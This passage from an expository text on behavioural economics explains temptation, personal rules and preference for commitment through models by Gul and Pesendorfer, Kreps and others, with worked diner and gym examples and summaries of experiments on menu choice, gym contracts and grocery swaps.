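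Now suppose Ben considers five evenings together. Eating crisps on all five is worth 13.7 and abstaining on all five is worth 14.5, so he prefers to abstain. If he discounted rewards by the same percentage for each day of delay, grouping the evenings would not change his preference. But eating crisps tonight and abstaining afterwards is worth 15.5, more than either of the other plans, so he will keep his vow only if he doubts that he would abstain after eating crisps tonight. If he expects that abstaining tonight would lead him to abstain on the other four evenings, he will keep the vow as long as he thinks a lapse tonight has more than about a 56 per cent chance of leading to crisps every evening.

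Kirby and Guastello tested part of this idea in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. They first found a pair of sums for each participant, who preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told participants that they would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose freely each time. A third switched to the larger, later sum. When the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46 per cent switched, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 per cent switched.

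The free-choice result supports Ainslie, because only the participants' own expectations tied the five choices together. But most people did not switch, and small sums of money may be a poor guide to vows about food or tobacco. Ainslie acknowledges that there is little direct research on personal rules. He also reports that in some studies of financial choices, constant-rate discounting fit about half of adults better than hyperbolic discounting did. He thinks these adults probably learned to compensate for an inborn tendency, but grouping choices would not help anyone who really discounted at a constant rate.

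The economists Bénabou and Tirole offer a different reason why a lapse matters. In their model, people don't know how strong their willpower is and can't accurately recall how tempted they felt in the past, so they judge themselves by what they did, in effect applying revealed preference to themselves. A weak-willed person may resist today to avoid learning that they are weak, because someone who remembers giving in will not even try next time. They are more likely to resist if they start out fairly confident and if lapses are hard to forget. This may be why some households keep cash for rent, food and fun in separate envelopes. They can still take the rent money, but they will remember doing so more easily than overspending from a single purse.

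On either account, the same choice can mean different things before and after a lapse. Suppose Ben eats nuts for ten evenings, gives in and eats crisps once, loses faith in his vow, and eats crisps for the next nine. While he believed in the vow, he was weighing a series of evenings. Afterwards he compares 6 units with 5 and takes the crisps, although he likes them as much as before. An observer who pools the 20 evenings will find that he chose each snack half the time and conclude that he is indifferent, although he was not indifferent on any evening.

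Fear of a lapse can also make people stricter than they would like to be. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a strong-willed person who doubts their own willpower may persevere even when the effort isn't worth it, because they would see giving in as a sign of weakness. The economists compare this to miserliness and workaholism. To an observer, such a person seems to care more about the future than the present, but they are acting out of fear that they care about the future too little.

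## Can choices between menus show what a restriction is worth?

An observer cannot tell from what Ben eats in the evening whether he is glad to have no crisps in the house. The observer could learn more by asking him in the morning whether he would rather come home to a kitchen with nuts and crisps or one with only nuts. If he strictly prefers the smaller menu, economists say he has a *preference for commitment*. They have worked out that, under certain assumptions, such choices between menus reveal how much a person would give up to have an option removed.

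### When more options are better

Someone with settled tastes who always acts on them will pick the best option from any menu, so a menu is worth exactly as much to her as its best option. A new option raises the menu's value if it beats all the others and otherwise changes nothing, so she never has a reason to want a smaller menu.

In 1979 the economist David Kreps considered people who don't yet know what they will want. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, illustrate his idea with a diner who is unsure whether she will fancy salad or steak, and who therefore prefers a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only one of them. Mark Dean, an economist, sets out the model in his lecture slides. In the version that Dean (2022) gives in *Preference for Commitment*, the value of a menu $A$ is

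$$U(A) = \sum_{s} \mu(s) \max_{x \in A} u(x, s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the person or the world, $\mu(s)$ is its probability, and $u(x,s)$ is the utility of option $x$ in that state. Dean's example is a choice made now between menus of drinks for 1 March. Suppose the day is equally likely to be cold or warm, cocoa is worth 4 on a cold day and nothing on a warm one, and lemonade is worth nothing on a cold day and 4 on a warm one. A menu with only one of the drinks is worth 2 on average, while a menu with both is worth 4. Uncertainty about future tastes therefore gives people a reason to keep options, but never to remove one.

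### Salad, fish and a burger

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) changed the theory so that an extra option can make a menu worse. In the paper's example, a diner chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. In the morning she would rather have a vegetarian meal than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger by lunch. If she prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal to one that serves both dishes, the hamburger tempts her. If she also thinks the restaurant with both is no better than one with only the hamburger, she expects to give in. If she ranks the restaurant with both strictly between the other two, she expects to resist and to find resisting unpleasant.

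Gul and Pesendorfer's main assumption is *set betweenness*. If Dora likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$, then a menu that combines them must rank somewhere between the two:

$$A \succeq B \quad \text{implies} \quad A \succeq A \cup B \succeq B$$

The symbol $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". The assumption follows from two simpler ones: a dish she doesn't eat can never make her better off, and only the most tempting dish on a menu can make her worse off. If she would choose a dish from $A$ when offered the combined menu, she could have the same dish at $A$ with no more temptation, so $A$ is at least as good as the combined menu. If the most tempting dish comes from $B$, she would face it at $B$ too, so the combined menu offers more choice with no stronger temptation and is at least as good as $B$.

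Together with some standard assumptions about consistent choice between menus and lotteries, set betweenness implies that the value of a menu has the form

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The function $u$ is Dora's ranking of the dishes in advance, and $v$ measures how tempting each one is at lunch. She eats the dish on the menu with the highest $u+v$. Her *self-control cost* is the $v$ of the most tempting dish on the menu minus the $v$ of the dish she eats.

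Dean works through an example with three dishes.

| Dish | Advance ranking $u$ | Temptation $v$ | $u+v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The formula then gives the value of each restaurant.

| Menu | What Dora eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Salad and fish | Salad | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Salad and burger | Burger | 5 − 4 = 1 |

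The burger lowers the menu's value by 3 because Dora eats it, and the fish lowers the value by 1 even though she never eats it. Someone with her lunch receipts would see that she bought a salad at each of the first two restaurants and conclude that the fish made no difference to her.

We can interpret these units using lotteries. If a coin flip decided whether Dora got the salad or the fish, and she had no say, the flip would be worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3 to her in advance, the same as choosing between them herself. She would therefore accept up to a 50 per cent chance of having to eat the fish in order to avoid resisting it.

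### What lunches and mornings reveal

Dora's lunches reveal only $u+v$, which ranks the burger first, the salad second and the fish last. Emil feels no temptation and likes burgers best. His $u$ is 5 for the burger, 4 for the salad and 3 for the fish, and his $v$ is 0 for everything. He and Dora will eat the same dish from every menu, so we can't tell them apart from what they eat, however many lunches we observe. But if the restaurant with salad and burgers took burgers off its menu, Dora would gain 3 units and Emil would lose 1.

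An observer can tell Dora and Emil apart by the restaurants they choose. Dora books the one that serves only salad, and Emil books the one that also serves burgers. The observer can recover all of Dora's $u$ from her choices among restaurants that serve a single dish, because she has nothing to resist there. Lotteries again show how far apart the values of $u$ are. Dora is indifferent between a fish-only restaurant and a lottery with a one-in-three chance of the salad-only restaurant and a two-in-three chance of a burger-only one, since (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.

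To measure temptation, Gul and Pesendorfer start with a menu on which the person resists something, then change the tempting option slightly and see how far the menu's value falls. For example, the menu of salad and fish is worth 3 to Dora. If the fish is replaced with a ticket that has a 90 per cent chance of fish and a 10 per cent chance of a burger, the ticket has a temptation of 1.3. Dora still eats the salad, so the menu is now worth 2.7. Since a one-tenth chance of a burger in place of fish lowers the value by 0.3, the burger is 3 units more tempting than the fish. Replacing the fish with the burger outright would give the wrong answer, because Dora would give in and have no temptation left to resist, and the value would fall by only 2.

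Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, except in certain extreme cases, if someone sometimes resists temptation, their ranking of menus determines $u$ and $v$ up to their zero points and one shared unit of measurement. It is therefore meaningful to say that resisting the fish is half as bad for Dora as having to eat it instead of the salad. No such comparison is possible for someone who always gives in, because only the order of their temptations matters and the units of $u$ and $v$ are unrelated.

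The formula also makes some demanding predictions. Dean points out that if someone can resist fish in favour of salad, and a burger in favour of fish, the formula implies that they can also resist a burger in favour of salad. Many people might manage the first two but not the third.

### Combining menu choices with later choices

Even a complete set of morning choices can be ambiguous. Farah gives salad and fish the same advance values as Dora, 4 and 2, but never struggles with temptation. On half of all days she isn't tempted and eats the salad, and on the other half she gives in at once and eats the fish. A menu with both is therefore worth 3 to her, the average of 4 and 2. Dora gives all three menus the same values as Farah, but for different reasons. Dean uses a case like this to show that ranking the menu with both dishes between the two single-dish menus does not prove that someone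 exercises self-control. Here, their lunch choices tell them apart, because Dora always eats the salad and Farah eats it only half the time.

Ahn and Sarver worked out what can be learned from choices between menus and from choices within them when people want flexibility, as in Kreps's model. Suppose that adding steak to a menu of salad raises its value by 1 for a diner who does not yet know what she will want. She might have a 50 per cent chance of wanting steak and prefer it by 2 units when she does, or a 10 per cent chance and prefer it by 10 units. Her choice of restaurant would be the same in both cases. Her lunches show how often she wants steak, but not how much she cares about having it on those days compared with having salad on the others. If she orders steak one day in ten, and steak adds 1 to the menu's value, her gain on steak days must be 10. An observer who has both kinds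 of data can therefore estimate what she would lose, on a day when she wants steak, if the restaurant stopped serving it.

This works only if a person's choices between menus fit her later choices from them. She must sometimes choose any option that makes a menu strictly better, and any option she sometimes chooses, except to break a tie, must make the menu strictly better. If she regularly orders steak but saw no value in having it on the menu, she failed to foresee that she would want it. Her lunches still show how often she orders steak, but no morning choice shows how much having it matters to her. If she prefers menus with steak but never orders it, she may value having a choice for its own sake.

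Dean and McNeill (2014) tested this theory in an experiment, reported in a paper with the same main title, *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. Participants chose between menus of work contracts and then decided how much work to do. Forty-eight per cent strictly preferred more flexibility. As the theory predicts, participants who were willing to pay to include an option were more likely to use it.

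Ahn and Sarver's result does not cover Dora, however, because they assume that a larger menu is never worse. Their conditions imply that two menus have the same value if they lead to the same lunches, but Dora eats salad from two menus and strictly prefers one of them. The conditions are also hard to check in practice, because doing so takes many choices, and someone who is surprised by her own lunch order will probably choose a different restaurant next time.

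### Regret and hindsight

Besides temptation, people may want fewer options because they expect to regret their choices. Todd Sarver published a model of this in 2008. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, explain that in his model, adding a lower-ranked option can make a menu worse, because the person may later wish they had chosen that option, but can never make the menu better.

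Suppose Greta isn't tempted by fish, but its quality varies. It is equally likely to be worth 6 or −2 to her, and she learns which only after ordering, when she sees the next table's plates. The fish is worth 2 on average, so she orders the salad, which is always worth 4. On good days she sees that the fish would have been 2 units better. If the regret hurts her as much as the gain she missed, it lowers the menu's value by 1 unit on average, so the menu of salad and fish is worth 3. Greta therefore makes the same choices as Dora, both between these menus and at lunch. An observer who attributed her preference for the smaller menu to self-control costs would correctly infer a loss of 1 unit but be wrong about its cause.

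A third dish could help. Suppose a soup has the same values as the fish, but is good on the days the fish is bad. For Greta, a menu of salad and fish is worth 3, and so is a menu of salad and soup. When all three are on the menu, something beats the salad by 2 every day, so the menu is worth only 2. Set betweenness rules this out because it requires the combination of two menus worth 3 to be worth 3 as well.

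This test isn't decisive, because temptation could break set betweenness too. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up, making them harder to resist on a longer menu. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness is too restrictive for a general theory of temptation. Dean gives an example in which someone can watch television, go for a jog or go to the gym. She expects television to tempt her away from the gym but not from a jog. If there is a small chance that she won't be tempted at all, she will want the gym on her menu as well. The menu with all three activities is then better than both the menu of television and jogging and the menu of television and the gym, so it does not fall between them.

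Other people's hindsight can have a similar effect. Cheung and Wang describe a physician who reads a diagnostic report and then chooses a treatment. Patients are equally likely to be either of two types, and the report helps her guess which, but she may later have to explain why she didn't choose what turned out to be best. With an established treatment and a standard one available, her patients get an average benefit of 6, against 8 if she always knew their type. Adding an experimental treatment raises these figures to 6.5 and 10, so the average shortfall grows from 2 to 3.5. If each unit of shortfall reduces her payoff by $K$, the longer menu is worth $6.5 - 3.5K$ to her and the shorter one $6 - 2K$. She will want to keep the experimental treatment off the list whenever $K$ is above 1/3, although her patients would do better on average with it.

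In this model, fear of scrutiny affects which treatments the physician wants available but not which one she picks. She always picks the treatment that looks best after the report, so her prescriptions alone show how informative her reports are but not how large $K$ is. Her choices between menus give only a minimum for $K$, because a better-informed physician who fears scrutiny more could make the same choices. Cheung and Wang prove that the two kinds of data together determine $K$, provided that she sometimes prefers a smaller menu.

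Their theory also suggests a way to tell scrutiny from temptation. If a person is worried about scrutiny, adding an option that is never better than a particular alternative already on the menu leaves the menu's value unchanged, because it gives nobody a reason to criticise her. If Dora is worried about temptation, adding a burger makes her menu worse even when she ranks it below salad in all circumstances. To use this test, the observer has to find an option that is worse than, or only as good as, the same alternative in all circumstances.

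### When the menu itself is tempting

Dora's choice of restaurant reveals her $u$ only if she isn't tempted when she makes it. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, argues that she may be. The thought of a burger at lunch might tempt her at breakfast, and she might book the burger restaurant while believing that she shouldn't. Her temptation would then show up as a failure to restrict herself. Noor gives the example of people addicted to alcohol or heroin who want treatment but often don't keep taking the drugs prescribed to help them abstain.

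Noor's own model shows how this would distort the evidence. In it, a person values a menu by Gul and Pesendorfer's formula plus some fraction of the temptation of its most tempting option, except in a hypothetical first period free of temptation. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 for Dora. The salad restaurant is still worth 4, but the one with salad and burgers is worth 1 + 3.6, or 4.6, so she books the second and the observer sees no preference for commitment.

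A smaller fraction causes a less obvious error. At 0.5, the restaurant with salad and burgers is worth 3 and Dora books the salad restaurant, as before. But a restaurant with only burgers is now worth 1 + 2 = 3, and one with only fish is worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. An observer who reads $u$ from single-dish menus will conclude that Dora ranks burgers above fish in advance, when she actually ranks fish higher. The observer could not detect this error from her choice between the salad restaurant and the mixed one.

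Noor proposes using delay instead. He interprets reversals like the one in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of the unpleasant job as evidence that distant temptations are easier to resist. An observer can therefore delay both options further and treat the ranking that emerges at long delays as the person's advance ranking. In his model, this gives the same result as Gul and Pesendorfer's method would in a period free of temptation.

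This way, the observer doesn't have to find a moment when the person feels no temptation. But the method works only if temptation fades as the options move further into the future and nothing else changes. The second condition is easier to accept for money than for meals, since what Dora would like to eat in five years may have little to do with what she thinks is good for her today.

### When people misjudge their own temptation

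A choice between menus also depends on how well the person forecasts what they will do later. Naive agents see no reason to restrict themselves, but Dean gives an example in which a person, here called Hugo, expects some temptation, though too little, and makes things worse by restricting himself. In advance, Hugo values salad at 5 and a burger at 1. Salad has no temptation. He expects the burger's temptation to be 5, but it will be 9.

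Someone offers Hugo a contract under which he pays $2 if he eats the burger. The fine lowers both the burger's value and its temptation by 2. Without the contract, he expects to give in, which makes the menu worth 1 to him. With it, he expects to eat the salad and suffer a self-control cost of 3, which makes the menu worth 2, so he signs. At lunch, the burger scores −1 + 7 = 6 and the salad scores 5, so he eats the burger and pays the fine. He ends up at −1 instead of the 1 he would have had without the contract. By signing, he showed that he expected to gain 1 unit from the contract, but he lost 2.

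An observer who knows a person's actual temptations can look for such mistakes in the restrictions the person accepts and refuses. The economist Le Yaouanq developed measures of naivety based on menu choices and found in an experiment that partial naivety was common. Observers should therefore treat a menu ranking as the person's estimate of what a restriction is worth, and check it against later behaviour where possible.

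### An experiment with a tempting story

Observers rarely see what people who prefer a smaller menu would have done with the larger one, because those people usually get the smaller menu. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed a laboratory experiment to solve this problem. She recruited 120 participants at New York University and had each write down a strange or incredible event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter then opened an envelope in front of everyone and looked surprised.

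Participants next had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second, for 45 minutes in most sessions. At five random moments they had to enter the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer. If they read the winning story during the task, they would be paid for only four of the five answers. Toussaert asked them to rank three menus: one in which they could not read the story, one in which they would certainly see it, and one in which they could decide during the task.

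Toussaert gave half the participants the free choice, however they had ranked it. The rest received a menu by a lottery that favoured the menus they had ranked higher. This design gave participants a reason to rank honestly and let her observe how people who wanted the story out of reach behaved when it was available.

Of the 120 participants, 43 (35.8 per cent) ranked the menus as Dora ranks restaurants, with no access to the story first, the free choice second and guaranteed access last. If people picked at random from the 13 possible rankings, 7.7 per cent would do so. Another 2.5 per cent ranked no access first and the other two equal, as people would if they were sure they would give in. About a third liked the free choice best, which fits Kreps's model better than Gul and Pesendorfer's. Another 6.7 per cent put the free choice last, below guaranteed access. Set betweenness excludes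 that ranking, but it would make sense for people who feel guilty about giving in when they could have resisted.

Some people may have ranked one menu above another even though they hardly cared which they got. Toussaert therefore asked participants to pay a little money, or work a few extra minutes, to get a menu they had ranked higher. When she treated anyone who refused the smallest amount as indifferent, the share with Dora's ranking fell to 23.3 per cent.

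The same ranking could come from people like Farah, who expect to give in some of the time. To check this, Toussaert asked participants to guess what someone with the same ranking would do if given the choice, and paid them $2 if they were right. Of the 43 who ranked the menus like Dora, 42 guessed that the other person would not read the story. Their own behaviour matched these guesses, as only one of the 27 who received the free choice read it, compared with 25 per cent of the other participants who had that choice.

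This is good evidence that some people prefer not to have an option even when they correctly expect to resist it. It also suggests that partial naivety, though common in Le Yaouanq's experiment, is not universal. Regret seems a less likely explanation here than in Greta's restaurant, because participants who didn't read the story had no way to find out during the task how good it was. But curiosity about a stranger's story for three quarters of an hour is a mild temptation, so participants' success in resisting it is weak evidence of how accurately smokers or dieters foresee their own behaviour.

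*Information and Temptation* (2023) later applied Toussaert's approach in an experiment on information that people might rather not see. Participants could learn whether their earlier decision to claim a bonus had reduced a donation to charity. The information was of no use for any later decision, which matters for identification because participants might otherwise have ranked the menus by how they planned to use it. Almost half had strict preferences among the menus.

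If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, resisting the story should also have been a strain on Toussaert's participants, so she checked whether their work suffered. Of those who had no access to the story, 51.7 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32.2 per cent of those who had a free choice. After she adjusted for how people had ranked the menus, the difference was about 19 percentage points and only marginally significant, and the experiment was too small to measure modest differences reliably. Toussaert concludes that limiting the availability of tempting goods could help people more than standard models of impatience predict, because in those models people who would have resisted anyway gain nothing from the limits.

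The experiment also measured how much participants would pay for the restriction. Of the 43 with Dora's ranking, 25 would pay something to have no access rather than a free choice. The average across all 43 was 14 cents, out of a maximum of 50. Among all participants, those with the free choice gave about 0.4 fewer correct answers, or roughly 80 cents in lost pay at $2 per answer. This estimate is imprecise and may be too high, but if it is roughly right, people who knew they would leave the story alone still underestimated how much it would distract them.

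## Does choosing a restriction prove a self-control problem?

Toussaert could observe how people who wanted a restriction behaved when they didn't get it. Most observers know only whether someone accepted or declined a restriction. If Ben pays a supermarket a small fee to block crisps from his online orders, they will probably conclude that he has trouble resisting crisps and is better off without them. If his sister declines the same offer, they will probably conclude that she has no such trouble. Experiments on gym visits, groceries and loans give reasons to doubt both conclusions.

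### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never earn them more money, so a member who expected to go as often as she thought best had no reason to take it. Even so, 49 per cent took it, as did 64 per cent when the target was 8 visits and 32 per cent when it was 16. The 12-visit contract also increased attendance by an average of 3.51 visits among members randomly assigned to receive it.

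Researchers often treat results like these as proof that people know about their self-control problems and want help. To test this, Carrera and colleagues also gave members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent chose the contract, depending on the limit. About half of the members who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, and at each threshold, members who accepted one kind were more likely to accept the other. A few people may want help to exercise less, but nobody can use a contract for at least 12 visits and one for fewer than 12 in the same plan.

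Carrera and colleagues explain this partly by errors in judging what the contracts are worth. Suppose that, for every member, both 12-visit contracts are worth $10 less than the unconditional $80 payment. Half the members see this and refuse. The other half misjudge each contract independently by $15, with overestimates and underestimates equally likely, so a contract looks either $5 better or $25 worse than the payment. A quarter of all members will then accept the contract for more visits, a quarter will accept the one for fewer, and half of those who accept a given contract will also accept the other. The errors average zero, but they can only raise take-up, because nobody would have accepted without them.

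Some members may also have felt that they ought to say yes. A general readiness to accept new offers would explain why people accepted both contracts. Wanting to please the researchers doesn't fully explain it, since members had no clear reason to think the researchers wanted both more visits and fewer. Carrera and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations, and found no sign that members had confused the two kinds of contract or answered carelessly.

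They measured awareness of self-control problems in another way. A member who expects to go 8 times and has no self-control problem should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10 for it, the other $2 suggests she wants the added incentive to go. On average, members valued getting themselves to the gym at $1.78 per additional visit, so many of them probably knew they had a problem. But this measure was only weakly related to who accepted the contracts.

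Accepting a contract also did not show that it was good for the person. Using a model of members' impatience, Carrera and colleagues estimated that those who accepted the 8-, 12- and 16-visit contracts lost the equivalent of an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 respectively, judged by their long-run interests. These estimates depend on the model, and a contract with a smaller penalty might have done better.

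### What take-up rates can tell us

In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) report that people's interest in contracts with penalties ranged from 11 to 73 per cent across 14 studies and averaged 22 per cent. They credit these figures to Carrera and colleagues, whose broader survey covers 33 studies of contracts that either remove options or add penalties. Only 17 of the 33 mention confusion, social pressure or other possible confounds, and only eight discuss them in depth. The average of 22 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people have a self-control problem and know it.

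People also restrict themselves for reasons other than temptation, as Schelling noted about people who leave money at home. Two studies in the survey raise the possibility that savers lock money away to keep it from friends or family. In the *Conquering the inner couch potato* experiments, participants could commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. A model in which they committed to strengthen their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they expected their willpower to fail.

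Accepting a restriction may be stronger evidence of a self-control problem when the person has experience with it. Carrera and colleagues describe a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, who offered contracts to data-entry workers. Workers with signs of a self-control problem were more likely to accept, but only after repeated exposure to the contracts. An observer should probably give more weight to a restriction that someone has renewed several times than to one they have just accepted.

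### Grocery orders and second thoughts

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, compared people's demand for a restriction with their earlier behaviour without one. They ran a free grocery delivery scheme for 389 customers of two shops in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, and didn't tell them it was an experiment. Each customer ordered $10 worth of food from a list of 20 items, half fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. When the basket arrived about a week later, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to swap up to four items for others from the list. Customers could have ordered any of these foods originally, so a swap reversed an earlier choice.

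Before customers could rule out swaps, 46 per cent of them made at least one. Swaps changed the balance between the two kinds of food in 112 baskets, and 96 of those ended up with less fruit and vegetables.

For later deliveries, customers could give up the option to swap, and 53 per cent did so at least once. Of those who had swapped before, 44 per cent gave up the option, compared with 60 per cent of those who had never swapped. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people restrict themselves because they know they will change their minds. The gap appears in both cities when customers are grouped by what they did at the first delivery.

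| Share who later gave up swaps | Swapped at first delivery | Did not swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 22.0% | 40.4% |
| Los Angeles | 59.1% | 90.5% |

The way Sadoff and colleagues made the offer may have affected the totals. In Chicago, the delivery person asked whether to bring extra items, and some customers may have said no to save him the trouble. In Los Angeles, the script made clear that either answer was fine. Politeness could explain the gap between customers who had swapped and those who hadn't only if it affected the two groups differently. A customer who was sure of her order also lost nothing by giving up swaps, so many who accepted the restriction may not have needed it.

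Sadoff and colleagues think the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Some earlier experiments had found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. In one, by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, people who changed their plans more were somewhat keener to commit, but this explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in demand for commitment. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they studied food, or because the people they observed didn't know they were in an experiment.

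But customers who swapped may have had good reasons to change their minds, in which case they had also learned that the option to swap was useful. In Los Angeles, Sadoff and colleagues found that customers were not detectably more likely to swap if they were hungrier at delivery than when they signed up, had become less sure of affording food, or had more children with them. This makes those explanations less likely but doesn't exclude others, such as a customer having bought carrots elsewhere during the week.

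### Which changes of mind rule out consistent preferences?

In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) worked out when an observer can exclude explanations of this kind. Suppose that on Monday, Ines orders a snack for Friday. There is an 80 per cent chance that on Friday she will prefer cake to fruit by 1 unit of utility, and a 20 per cent chance that she will have had a heavy lunch and will prefer fruit by 5 units. On Monday, fruit is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, so she orders fruit. If she can change her order on the day, she will switch to cake on four Fridays out of five. On Monday she would have approved of every switch, so she hasn't given in to temptation.

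In Strack and Taubinsky's terms, Ines is *time-consistent*. On Friday she chooses by the utilities she has that day, and on Monday she chooses by the average of the utilities she might have on Friday, weighted by their true probabilities. As with the diner and her steak, an observer who sees Ines on many Fridays learns how often she prefers cake, but not by how much.

With two options, the rest of the argument takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the probability that Ines prefers fruit on Friday. Let $G$ be her average gain from having fruit on those days, and $L$ her average loss from having fruit on the other days. Ordering fruit on Monday is consistent if

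$$pG > (1-p)L$$

If $p$ is above zero, a large enough $G$ satisfies this, and the observer's data can't exclude it. For example, if $p$ is 0.2, $G$ must be more than 4 times $L$. If $p$ is zero, no value of $G$ works. The observer can therefore reject time consistency only if Ines orders fruit and then prefers cake every Friday.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that the same holds for longer menus if the options lie along a line, as with the share of a job to do today rather than tomorrow. The person's later preferences must also be strict and *single-peaked*, meaning that options get worse the further they are from her favourite, and the observer must know her complete advance ranking. Her choices then contradict time consistency exactly when she ranks some option $x$ above another option $y$ in advance but ranks $y$ above $x$ in every later state.

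This is because the observer can check the options one at a time, starting with the one she ranks lowest in advance. If she later prefers it to one particular option in every state, that pair is the contradiction. If not, the observer can choose utilities that make it as bad as necessary on average without changing how the options rank in any state. The observer can then set it aside and repeat the check with the next lowest option. If no contradiction turns up, these utilities explain all her choices.

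When the observer knows only part of the advance ranking, a chain of preferences may also produce a contradiction. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C to D in advance, but later always prefers B to C and D to A. No pair of options is ranked in opposite ways, but the four preferences together form a cycle. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment on changed plans that has found either kind of contradiction.

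If the options don't lie along a line, the observer may have to compare lotteries to find a contradiction. But no contradiction can exist if every option is sometimes the person's favourite. Both the softmax rule and the statistical model that Sadoff and colleagues used have this property. They still rejected consistent preferences, with a probability below 1 per cent that chance alone would produce such a result. But their test assumes that random shocks favour no food over another, so it doesn't allow for news that tends to make snacks more attractive on the day.

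### Changed plans are still evidence

Strack and Taubinsky apply their argument to a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which about 50 per cent of participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only about 20 per cent chose one on the day. People with the same tastes as Ines could produce these figures if 62 per cent of them already knew on Monday how they would feel on Friday and 38 per cent did not. A fifth of those who knew, and all of those who did not, would order the healthy snack, about 50 per cent in total. On the day, only the 20 per cent who had eaten a heavy lunch would want it, and everyone who changed their mind would switch to the unhealthy snack.

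Estimates of how impatient people are have the same weakness. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a worker who plans to split a job equally between two dates but does, on average, only 45 per cent of it on the first. The weight this worker puts on future effort (80 per cent in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example) ranges from 15 to 817 per cent, depending on assumptions about what the worker learns between planning and starting, and how quickly extra effort becomes harder. A weight above 100 per cent would mean that the worker gives more weight to future effort than to effort today.

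But the theorem sets a very high standard of proof. If Ines preferred fruit on only 1 per cent of Fridays, she could still count as time-consistent, but only if fruit mattered more than 99 times as much on those days as cake did on the others. Few observers would believe that about a snack. Strack and Taubinsky themselves doubt that coincidence explains why most changes of plan favour immediate pleasure. Such changes make a self-control problem more likely but don't prove that one exists.

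Money can help to measure how much each choice matters. Suppose Ines would pay $1 on Monday to have fruit rather than cake. On Friday, there is an 80 per cent chance that she would pay $1 to have cake instead, and a 20 per cent chance that she would pay $5 to have fruit. On average, she would pay only 20 cents for fruit on Friday, whereas a time-consistent person's average would still be $1. This test works only if her appetite doesn't affect how much she values the money, which is easier to believe if she will pay much later. The test also can't show why she is inconsistent. She may have misjudged how often she has a heavy lunch, or she may find it unpleasant to resist the cake, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory.

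Offering Ines a restriction would not settle the question either. She gains 1 unit from being able to switch to cake on 80 per cent of Fridays, so she should refuse to give up that option. A customer with settled tastes loses nothing by giving it up and might do so to keep the delivery short. If some customers in Sadoff and colleagues' study were like Ines and others had settled tastes, those who had swapped would be less likely to accept the restriction, even if nobody had a self-control problem.

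The behaviour of individual customers over time is consistent with this possibility. The correlation between swapping at one delivery and swapping at another was between 0.20 and 0.33. From this, Strack and Taubinsky calculate that lasting differences between people explain only 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in swapping. Much of the rest may come from changing circumstances.

### Why people refuse restrictions that would help them

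Suppose each gym visit gives Jonas 10 units of later benefit and, on an ordinary morning, takes 7 units of effort. When he plans ahead, he wants to go. But in the morning he counts later benefits at only 55 per cent of their value, the average that Carrera and colleagues estimated for their gym members. The benefit then seems worth 5.5 units, less than the effort, so he stays at home. A contract that forced him to go would leave him 3 units better off every ordinary morning.

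On some mornings, however, Jonas is ill or his daughter needs him, and the burden of going would be 25 units. The contract would then leave him 15 units worse off, because without it he would sensibly stay at home. If more than one morning in six is like this, the contract does him more harm than good, and he should refuse it even though he knows he has a self-control problem on every ordinary morning.

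Naivety lowers demand further. Carrera and colleagues estimated that members expected to count later benefits at 84 per cent of their value. If Jonas expects this too, he thinks a visit will seem worth 8.4 units in the morning, more than the effort of 7. He therefore expects to go on every ordinary morning without the contract. As he sees it, the contract offers no gain and some risk of loss, so he will refuse it even if bad mornings are extremely rare.

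A milder contract leaves Jonas more flexibility. If he loses only 2 units whenever he misses a visit, that is enough to get him to the gym on ordinary mornings, and on bad mornings he can stay at home and accept the loss. The contract is now worth having as long as fewer than 60 per cent of mornings are bad, though a naive Jonas would still see no use for it. But a small penalty can backfire, as Hugo's did. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, argues that offering commitment helps people who fully understand their self-control problem but may harm those who only partly understand it.

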